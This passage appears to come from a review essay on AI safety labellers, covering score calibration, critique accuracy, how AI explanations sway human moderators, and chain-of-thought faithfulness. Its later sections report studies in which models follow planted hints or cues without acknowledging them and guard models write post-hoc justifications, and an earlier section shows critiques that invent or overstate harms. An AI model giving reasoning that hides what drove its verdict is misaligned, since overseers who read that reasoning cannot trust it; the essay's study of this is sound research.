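*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports a similar gap. At a 1% false positive rate, the small classifier LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning guard model caught 10.1%. The two models are very different, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The Apple experiment is stronger evidence because it switched reasoning on and off within each model.

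The LeanGuard paper also explains why a developer can't fix the problem by rescaling the scores. Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling 0.98 and 0.99 to 0.6 and 0.9 might improve calibration, but any safe item that ranked above a harmful one would still rank above it.

Na measured calibration in the later work on text and images. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups labels by confidence and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight. ResponseGuard, the label-only model, had a calibration error of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's scores more or less confident by the same rule, reduced it to 1.5%. The reasoning model had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its recall at the 1% limit.

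ResponseGuard's scores were good enough to identify doubtful cases. When Na set aside the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A developer could send the doubtful half to a person or a slower reasoning model. Identifying doubtful cases is much harder when nearly every score is 0 or 1.

Leaving out the reasoning doesn't guarantee reliable confidence scores, though. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard give their labels directly and were among the most accurate models in *Safety Reconstructed*, but their confidence was unreliable. Qwen3Guard made substantially more mistakes at over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model.

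### Asking the labeller how confident it is

A developer can also ask the labeller to state its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the stated number with the probability of the verdict token. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Source of the score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
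| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Filtering flags by the labeller's stated confidence caught no harmful items on five of the nine test sets with reasoning off, and on four with reasoning on. The likely cause is rounding. If the labeller gives its highest score, such as "unsafe, 95", to 3% of the safe messages, no threshold can produce a false positive rate between 0% and 3%, so a developer who needs a rate under 1% has to reject every flag.

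Models use few of the scores available to them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate chatbot responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of comparisons between similar responses ended in a tie.

Still, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. Landesberg also asked GPT-5 for the probability that one response was better than another. These answers had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. This is consistent with the Apple result, because rounded numbers can be right on average and still be too coarse to pick out the most suspicious 1% of messages. Reasoning also improved QwQ's stated confidence but worsened its token probabilities, which left little difference between them.

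Developers who use commercial models may be unable to measure confidence from token probabilities. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), many leading models no longer give users these probabilities, partly because outsiders could use them to copy the model. Even when the probabilities are available, they may be useless. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that they exceeded 0.999 when the judge had to answer in a structured format. In three Qwen3.5 models, confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

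Qi and colleagues instead calculated confidence from the written reasoning, for example by checking whether the individual steps agreed with the verdict. On the Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones rose from 0.32–0.49 to 0.56–0.70, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is a clear improvement but still a weak signal, and the tests covered fact-checking and similar tasks rather than safety labels.

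### Ways to recover a useful score

Chegini and colleagues added an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if the model was at least a given percentage certain. On ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, requiring 90% certainty raised recall at the 1% limit with reasoning on, from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction probably changes the conclusion of the reasoning in doubtful cases, so that fewer safe messages score near 100%. Overall, the models still had higher recall with reasoning off.

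Averaging the scores with and without reasoning can separate messages that score the same with reasoning. If two messages both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.9 and 0.3 without it, their averages are about 0.95 and 0.65. The score with reasoning sorts the messages into two groups, and the score without reasoning ranks the messages within each group. The second score adds little computation because it requires no written analysis.

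The paper's main results for this method concern hallucinations. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ's recall at the 1% limit was 26.6% with reasoning off, 70.6% with it on, and 79.2% with the average. For safety labels from the five general models, reported in an appendix, the average gave about the same recall as turning reasoning off, from 3.1 points lower to 1.3 points higher. It was the most accurate option for three of the five models and within a point of the best for the other two. So for safety labels, averaging can preserve any accuracy gained by reasoning without giving up much recall, but it doesn't improve recall much over turning reasoning off. The researchers didn't report the average for the fine-tuned safety model, which had lost the most recall.

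A judge that rates responses from 1 to 9 gives every score some probability, but developers usually keep only the most likely score. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, while another has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would get a 7, but using the whole distribution gives means of 7.4 and 5.4.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the mean of the judge's score distribution was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The benefit depended on whether the judge reasoned first. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench when the judge scored each response separately.

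| Judge | Reasoning, most likely score | Reasoning, mean | No reasoning, most likely score | No reasoning, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 90.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.2% | 73.0% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.9% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion | 65.9% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

Taking the mean of a judge's distribution of judgements improved all four judges when they didn't reason first, but only GPT-4o when they did, because reasoning leaves little spread to average over. When GPT-4o picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, reasoning cut the standard deviation of its judgements from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1.

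Smaller judges still needed reasoning when they named the better response directly. Using the mean, Prometheus 2 was 74.2% accurate on safety with reasoning and 55.5% without. It did better without reasoning when it scored the responses separately, so a developer with a small model may gain more from changing the question than from adding reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt for each type of question. They also measured accuracy, so their results don't show how much the mean would help a filter with a strict limit on false alarms.

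In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model reconsider its decisions on real moderation tasks at Meta. After reasoning, the model gave a first decision, answered several specific questions (such as whether the content included a link), and then gave a final decision. On one task, this raised recall from 5% to 59% at a threshold where 90% of flags were correct. On another task, averaging over several chains of thought gained only 3 to 5 points, and a single chain at the same higher temperature already gained 3.

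**Reading the hidden states.** In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a simple formula that uses a reasoning judge's hidden states at the last token to predict whether its verdict is right. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the calibration error for a 70-billion-parameter Llama was 0.025 with this method, compared with 0.131 for the model's stated confidence. The method took about a tenth of the computing needed to sample ten verdicts and count how often they agreed.

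The method tended to underestimate accuracy on easy comparisons. On RewardBench, its error with the same model was 0.067, compared with 0.045 for stated confidence. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a set of verdicts already marked right or wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking, so a developer would still have to test recall at the chosen false positive rate.

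### When a plain yes or no is enough

Extreme scores do no harm if the developer never uses them. An evaluator who counts harmful replies from two chatbots needs accurate labels, not probabilities. So does a team that has people review every flagged message and can handle the number of flags. In these cases, reasoning is worth using if it improves the error rates at the default threshold.

A filter can also use a plain yes or no if its false positive rate is already low enough. On the Covid-19 questions, QwQ with reasoning flagged 2.4% of the correct answers at the default threshold, so reaching 1% required removing a little more than half of the false alarms. The fine-tuned safety model flagged 15.3%, so reaching 1% required removing more than 90% of them.

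Developers can check this before choosing a labeller by running it on a random sample of safe messages from their own traffic. If it flags none of 300, they can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 1%. If it flags 45, they will need to raise the threshold, which makes the quality of the scores important.

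## Are the harms it names real, and do they help a human reviewer?

A labeller that explains its verdict usually names some real harms, but it may exaggerate or invent others, especially if the prompt tells it to find harm. Its explanations can help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss, but can also lead them to accept its mistakes. In an experiment on reporting illegal posts, people chose the correct legal category 46% of the time when given one wrong suggestion with a rationale, and 74% of the time when given arguments for and against several categories, even though the arguments favoured the same wrong answer.

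### A right label can have wrong reasons

In the missed-tablets example, a labeller could call the double dose "unsafe" on the grounds that the reply is disrespectful to older people. The label is right, but the reply contains no disrespect. Another labeller could describe the danger of an overdose correctly and still answer "safe" after rating the risk as small. A test of label accuracy counts the first labeller as right and the second as wrong, regardless of their reasons.

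This is a problem if a person reads the reasons to check a decision, or if a model uses them to rewrite a bad response, but not if a filter uses only the label.

A model may also be better at detecting a flaw than at naming it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to judge whether a summary had any flaws and to write critiques of it. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between this ability and the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones was narrowing. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

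### Critiques and revisions in Constitutional AI

Before collecting any preference labels, Bai and colleagues used critiques to produce examples of harmless responses for training. The procedure had four steps:

1. They gave a model trained only to be helpful a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. They asked the model to critique its own response.
3. They asked it to rewrite the response in light of the critique.
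4. They repeated steps 2 and 3, drawing new instructions at random each time, until they had four revisions.

In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its answer, describing the hacking as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and revises it to advise against hacking. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds and on ordinary helpful responses.

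To find out whether the critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues also asked for revisions directly, without the critique in step 2. A preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored both kinds of revision. With small models, the revisions made after a critique scored as more harmless. With large models, the scores were almost the same, though the critiqued revisions were always slightly ahead. A large model can presumably work out what to change without writing it down first. Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are less reliable, so this small lead is weak evidence that critiques help large models.

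The researchers read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original responses. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a critique is inaccurate and barely affects the revision, a reader can learn little from it about why the response changed.

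Their own example shows how critiques can go wrong. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gives practical tips. The table shows what happened over the four rounds.

| Round | Main point of the critique | Is it justified? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The response gives practical advice on committing a crime | Yes, though the critique adds a doubtful claim that stealing sweets and gum harms poorer communities |
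| 2 | The response is "perfect" | Yes, it now condemns theft and suggests food banks |
| 3 | The response should also point out that theft is illegal | No, it already does |
| 4 | Discussing illegality may be too intense for young children | No, nothing suggests that the user is a child |

The model added "Please do not commit a crime" after the third critique, then removed every mention of the law after the fourth. The final response is still harmless but has lost a relevant fact. The fourth critique probably came from an instruction to look for anything inappropriate for young children, one of the 16 the researchers drew from.

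### Instructions that assume the response is harmful

Another of those instructions begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful". It assumes that the response is harmful and asks only for the details. A model can reject that assumption, but following the instruction literally means finding something to criticise. The 16 instructions vary in how far they lead the model:

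| What the instruction asks for | Number of instructions |
|---|---|
| Ways in which the response is harmful | 3 |
| Ways in which it may be harmful or objectionable | 2 |
| The strongest argument that it is harmful or could be improved | 4 |
| Anything harmful in it | 1 |
| Whether it is harmful or inappropriate | 6 |

Assuming harm was reasonable in the first round, because the prompts were meant to provoke harmful responses and usually did. It was less reasonable in later rounds, since the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The assumption would usually be wrong for a labeller that reads ordinary traffic. An unfounded criticism also has worse consequences in labelling, because a labeller that bases its verdict on one raises a false alarm, whereas in Constitutional AI it led to an unnecessary rewrite.

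Some evidence from general questions suggests that a question's framing can mislead models. *FramingQA* (2026) describes language models as highly susceptible to framing, and attributes this to their reasoning from a false assumption in the question. Each test question mentions either the correct answer or a wrong one, and appears in a plain and a negated form. Negating the question reverses the correct response but leaves the mentioned answer unchanged, so the test can show whether a model is following the facts or the suggestion.

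*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured more generally how prompt wording affects safety labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 versions of the labelling prompt. Depending on the version, it labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. All the prompts had the same definition of harm and allowed either verdict, so wording can matter a great deal even when the prompt doesn't assume harm. Without human labels for comparison, we can't tell whether the higher figure includes many false alarms or the lower one reflects many misses.

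A more thorough search for harm doesn't necessarily produce more flags. Under half of Zhang's prompts, the labeller had to split each response into claims and answer "harmful" if any claim gave usable dangerous information. It labelled 10.7% of responses harmful on average with these prompts, compared with 13.6% with the prompts for one overall judgement.

A researcher could measure the effect of a leading instruction directly by giving one labeller the same harmless responses under two prompts. One prompt would ask how each response is harmful, and the other would ask whether it is harmful and, if so, how. The difference in false positive rates would be the effect of assuming harm. None of these studies made that comparison, so the size of the effect on safety labels is still unknown.

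A developer can avoid the problem by first asking the model whether there is anything to criticise. Saunders and colleagues' models had to write a critique even of a perfect summary, but the researchers could first calculate how likely the model was to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the summary had a flaw. A developer can request a critique only when this probability is high enough. However, a safety labeller used this way gives its verdict before its reasons, so the verdict can't draw on them.

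### How to score a critique

A critique can contain both true and false claims, so calling it simply right or wrong loses information. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced a method called MetaCritique that scores each claim separately. GPT-4 first writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review, to serve as references. It then splits both critiques into the smallest claims that make sense alone and checks them one by one. The scores are:

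precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all claims in the reference critique

F1 combines the two in the same way as it does for labels.

Suppose a critique of the reply about the tablets makes four claims:

- The reply recommends a double dose.
- A double dose of some medicines is dangerous.
- The reply doesn't ask which medicine the grandmother takes.
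- The reply tells the user to hide the mistake from a doctor.

The first three claims are true and the last is false, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. If the reference critique contains the three true claims and two others, that the reply should have suggested calling a pharmacist and that older people can be more sensitive to an overdose, recall is 3/5, or 60%. F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or about 67%.

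Precision and recall count all claims equally, which is a weakness. Leaving out the danger of a double dose would lower recall as much as leaving out the pharmacist, and a critique that made only one true but trivial claim would have perfect precision.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 flawed answers to general tasks such as answering questions and summarising, not on safety tasks. GPT-4's checks of individual claims agreed with the human labels 85–89% of the time, about as often as another person's did. The resulting F1 scores for model-written critiques correlated at 0.89 with scores based on human checks, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 gave each critique an overall rating.

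Human critiques had the highest precision, at 83%, but their recall was only 61%. GPT-3.5 had 81% precision and 64% recall. People made roughly three claims per critique, while the models made roughly eight. At 80% precision, a critique with eight claims contains one or two false ones on average.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied this scoring to safety critiques in *SAFETY-J*. Their labeller, also called SAFETY-J, has 7 billion parameters and gives a label and a critique in English or Chinese. Human experts wrote reference critiques for 599 exchanges, and another model split the critiques into claims and checked them. The table shows the English results, averaged over critiques.

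| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY-J, 7 billion | 90.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| ShieldLM, 7 billion | 90.5% | 67.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 61.3% | 67.2% |

The precision scores, at about nine in ten, measure whether the critiques describe the chatbot's response accurately, not whether the harms they name are real. The checking model's instructions defined a claim as correct if the response mentioned it and incorrect otherwise. Suppose a reply recommends a double dose and mentions no danger. Under that rule, the claim "the reply recommends a double dose" would pass, but "a double dose could be dangerous" should fail.

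The worked example in the instructions is more lenient. Its critique claims that looking through a boyfriend's phone may invade his privacy and could affect the relationship. The whole claim is marked correct, even though the response mentions only privacy. Recall is more informative because it compares the critique with what experts wrote, but it gives a labeller no credit for a real harm that the experts overlooked.

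SAFETY-J writes its critique after the label. When Liu and colleagues trained it to write the critique first, its labels became less accurate on all five test sets, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Leaving critiques out of the training data also reduced accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. Learning to write critiques therefore seems to have improved the labels, even though each label comes before its critique. A developer who needs only the label could stop the model before it writes the critique to save computation.

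The critiques also helped another model improve its responses. Of 100 responses to difficult Chinese prompts, human experts judged 42 safe. After the model revised them using critiques from the first version of SAFETY-J, 61 were safe, and with critiques from the final version, 78 were. The gap between the two versions is larger than chance would normally produce, so the content of a critique can matter. However, unlike Bai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues didn't test revisions made without a critique, so part of the improvement over the original responses may come from having a second attempt.

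All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. More recent projects had people judge the reasons directly, and both the tasks and the results were very different. Online workers assessed individual entries from the long lists of possible effects in SafetyAnalyst's trees, and found little more than half of the harmful ones plausible. A legal expert assessed CourtGuard's complete decisions and almost always agreed with them.

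### Do critiques help people find flaws?

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's critiques helped paid workers find more flaws in summaries of long passages. Some workers had no critiques, while others saw up to eight and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Finding what is wrong with a summary is similar to safety labelling, though not the same task.

Workers with help found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose. To check that workers weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote, the researchers included misleading summaries, each with a deliberately hidden flaw, and had the person who wrote each one judge the critiques of it.

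| Critiques of misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The model's critiques clearly helped people find real flaws. They also led to more invalid critiques, because the total number of critiques increased while the share that were valid stayed about the same. The figures imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

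Every misleading summary had a flaw, so this check can't show what happens when a text is fine. On summaries written by the model, workers found something to criticise in 54% of cases without help and 78% with it. The increase may reflect both real flaws and unnecessary criticism. The uncertainty matters for safety labelling because most of the content a reviewer sees may be harmless.

### Reviewing hateful and illegal posts

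Two studies come closer to safety labelling, though both used social media posts rather than chatbot responses. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to decide whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and tagged, for example as the target of the attack or a dehumanising comparison.

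The general description made no difference to speed, and most moderators read it only when in doubt. The highlighted words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. For 100,000 posts, that would save about 37 hours. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, and 84% of the moderators preferred the highlighted version.

These explanations came from a human-annotated dataset because the best available model couldn't produce such tags reliably enough. The researchers deliberately attached wrong explanations to 10% of the posts, and these didn't significantly affect accuracy either. The moderators were experienced and knew the policy, which may have kept the wrong explanations from misleading them. Calabrese and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post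 was hateful.

In the second study, ordinary internet users were easier to mislead. For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed. The participants had to report illegal posts and choose the section of German law that each one broke, such as the section on hate speech or incitement. A third had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested section, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several sections, none highlighted.

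Each participant with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another. The wrong advice favoured the same incorrect section in both groups. The table compares the two kinds of help.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct section when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct section when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
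| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Which kind of help is better depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 95% of the time, these figures give an overall accuracy of 84.7% with a single suggestion and 81.6% with arguments on both sides. If it is right 70% of the time, they give 74.5% and 79.6%. The two kinds of help are equally accurate when the model is right about 86% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the difference between them when the model was right could be due to chance.

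Plausible mistakes misled participants the most. Participants were more likely to reject a section of the law unrelated to the post than one that almost applied. This is a concern for safety labelling because a capable model's wrong rationales will usually sound plausible.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasons, because the group with one suggestion also saw an option already highlighted. People might have followed the highlighting even without the reasons. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the results can't show whether AI reasons lead to false alarms. Participants with either kind of help wrote no better explanations for their reports than people who worked alone.

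### When reasons make people too trusting

The remaining experiments concern factual or general questions, not safety labels, but they help explain why people follow wrong advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, a warning that readers don't get from a wrong but consistent explanation.

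Help can still raise average accuracy if people gain more from the right answers than they lose to the wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of help that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People who saw the model's wrong answers still adopted them more than half the time.

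*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) looked for a kind of help that avoids this problem. Human raters and a model that searched the web checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote.

The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the people scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

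Raters then saw different parts of the model's output. When they saw its reasoning, labels and confidence, they relied on the model too much. When they saw only the search results and selected quotations, they did better, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies the raters were right about roughly 85% of the low-confidence sentences. This evidence helped them when the model was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

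A comparable tool for safety labelling could show a reviewer the relevant rule and the passage it might apply to, without the model's verdict or argument. Such a tool would help most with harms visible in the text. For the missed tablets, the reviewer would also need a reliable source on the medicine.

The best kind of help may also change as reviewers gain experience. In Jain and colleagues' later rounds, the raters had improved with practice, and seeing only the evidence no longer made them more accurate. The forms of help that pushed them towards an answer now made them less accurate than they were without help.

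## Does the written reasoning decide the label?

A labeller would probably have given the same label in most cases without writing out its reasoning. In a minority of cases, the reasoning makes the label better or worse, and it is hard to tell from the text which cases those are.

A reason can be correct without being the one that produced the label. Suppose a labeller calls the double-dose reply "unsafe" and explains that too much of some medicines is dangerous. If that reason produced the label, it tells a reviewer how the labeller will probably treat other dosing advice. But the labeller may have reacted to the words "tablets" and "double" and then written a suitable explanation. In that case, it might also flag a reply that warns against doubling the dose. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the label, and post-hoc if the labeller wrote it to fit a label it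 had already chosen.

### Tests that change the reasoning

Researchers can't directly observe how a model reached its answer, so they change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

The researchers cut each chain short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with none of the chain as with all of it, the chain probably didn't affect the answer. They also inserted mistakes, and on one problem this changed the answer. In that problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain. The model continued from there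 to 6%, which wasn't one of the options, then picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The dependence score is roughly the share of answers that changed when the chain was cut short, averaged over the cutting points.

| Questions | Dependence on the chain | Accuracy gained from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | +15.3 points |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | +1.0 |
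| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | +0.8 |

On the logic questions, the chain of thought changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, because it turned almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Reasoning may therefore change individual labels even when accuracy is the same with and without it, as in the LeanGuard comparison.

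Replacing the chain of reasoning with a row of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from extra computing time alone. Rewording the chain made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording didn't encode useful hidden information.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than the 175-billion one did. On addition problems, models depended on their reasoning less as they got larger and as the sums got easier. If safety labelling follows the same pattern, a capable labeller's reasoning will often be post-hoc, because most messages are easy to label. Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, just as a person who recognises a scam at a glance can correctly explain afterwards what gave it away.

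### Tests that plant a hint

Researchers can also add something to the prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Lanham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) used worked examples in the prompt to favour a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave other reasons. A simpler version adds a sentence such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. That study tested reasoning models, which write a long private chain of thought before the answer that the user sees.

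A reviewer who reads only a model's answer misses much more than one who also reads its thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its thinking nor its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. These rates also depend on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated grader classified 69.7% of the reasoning chains as faithful, while another classified 82.6% as faithful.

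Models that judge other models' responses have the same weakness. *The Silent Judge* (2025) falsely labelled responses with a date ("2025" or "1950") or a type of writer ("human" or "LLM"). The judges favoured responses marked as recent or human, but their explanations didn't mention the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that planted cues shifted the judges' verdicts more on creative writing than on factual answers, where the judges occasionally acknowledged the cues.

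The acknowledgement rate counts every explanation, including those for verdicts that the cue didn't affect, so a very low rate may be less bad than it sounds. If swapping the labels changes 4% of verdicts, a judge with accurate explanations would need to mention the labels in only about 4% of them. These judges were also rating quality rather than harm, but a note that another system had already flagged the message could sway a safety labeller in the same way.

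Even if a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, the hint may have influenced which steps the model wrote, and those steps may have produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests for this by replacing chains that didn't mention the hint with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using its chain.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) evaluates a possible defence in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and must then score the responses using only those notes. This stops the judge from choosing its evidence after giving a verdict, but it can still quote selectively to support a verdict it was already likely to give.

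### Does a guard model decide before it reasons?

The most direct evidence on safety labellers comes from two measurements in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, the LeanGuard paper. When a reasoning guard model wrote its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. The second measurement used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's hidden state how strongly the model leans towards "harmful". The probe was fitted to the hidden state at the verdict, then applied to earlier points in the reasoning. Its average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. The paper concludes that the model settles on a verdict before it reasons and then justifies it.

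The way these models learn to reason makes this plausible. GuardReasoner learned from GPT-4o's justifications of known labels. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) makes the same criticism of reasoning guard models in general. But the trained model doesn't see the correct label when it labels a new message, so it could still be working out the label as it writes.

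The paper adds an argument from information theory. If X is the message, Y its true label and R the reasoning, then

I(Y; R | X) = 0

This means that once the message is known, the reasoning provides no further information about the true label. That is correct, because the model produces the reasoning from the message, with at most some random variation. But the written steps in long multiplication also add no information to the two original numbers, and most people still need them to get the right product. The paper accepts that reasoning could likewise make a label easier to compute, so its case that this doesn't happen in guard models rests on the two measurements.

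### What the two measurements leave open

Resampling compares one chain of thought with another. To find out whether the chain matters, a researcher has to compare the model's verdict with the one it would have given without a chain. For example, a model that multiplies 17 by 24 step by step may get 408 every time, so resampling never changes the answer, but the model might often be wrong without those steps. Du and colleagues give a similar example from logic, in which a strong model may reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. No single step then appears to matter, even though the answer depends on the steps being right.

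Jayarao and colleagues made a similar comparison by switching thinking on and off. In the largest Qwen model they tested, thinking changed a right safety verdict to a wrong one, or the reverse, in almost 9% of cases. That model was not specially trained to label, so thinking may change a trained guard model's verdicts less often.

Majority voting also hides some variation. If each new chain has a 30% chance of ending in the other label, a majority vote over five chains will give that label only about 16% of the time.

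Even a 5% change in labels could matter, depending on which ones change. Suppose a labeller's first impression is wrong on 150 of 1,000 messages and its reasoning changes 51 verdicts. If all 51 changes are corrections, 99 errors remain, about a third fewer than before. The LeanGuard paper's formula gives a minimum of (1 − ε) × 150 remaining errors, where ε is the share of verdicts that change. When ε is 5.08%, the minimum is 142. But the formula holds only if wrong first impressions are no more likely to change than right ones. Wrong ones probably are more likely to change, because errors and changes of mind are both most common in doubtful cases.

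The probe average could also stay flat even if the scores for individual messages changed a lot. If half the scores rose from 0.47 to 0.87 and the other half fell from 0.87 to 0.47, the average would be 0.67 at both points, though every score had crossed the halfway mark. Results for individual messages would be more informative, especially for those the model initially got wrong.

A probe may also detect a text's topic rather than the model's decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested probes on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was checking code for security flaws. The probes could recover the content of the model's reasoning from its hidden states, but their advantage over ordinary text classifiers was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on another model's analyses. To test for a causal effect, the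 researchers removed the pattern the probe had found, which changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11 cases. This is stronger evidence than a probe reading alone, although the difference was only just larger than chance would normally produce.

The rising probabilities that Chegini and colleagues found are hard to reconcile with the idea that the verdict is always fixed in advance. For the safe message that ended at 99% "unsafe", the model initially favoured the right label, and its reasoning seems to have led it to the wrong one. A single example can't show how often this happens.

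### When models decide whether to answer

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open reasoning models about 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,900 harmless ones, and recorded whether each model answered or refused. This task is related to labelling because the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

They trained a probe to predict the final decision from the hidden state at the first token of the model's thinking. Given one prompt that ended in a refusal and another that ended in an answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time. The first word was almost useless for prediction, so the signal was in the hidden state. This signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's error rate, averaged over refusals and answers, was still between 12% and 24%, depending on the model.

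Ri and colleagues then kept the first fifth of a model's thinking and generated eight responses from it. The responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Later thinking therefore rarely changes the outcome, but the first fifth may still have helped decide it.

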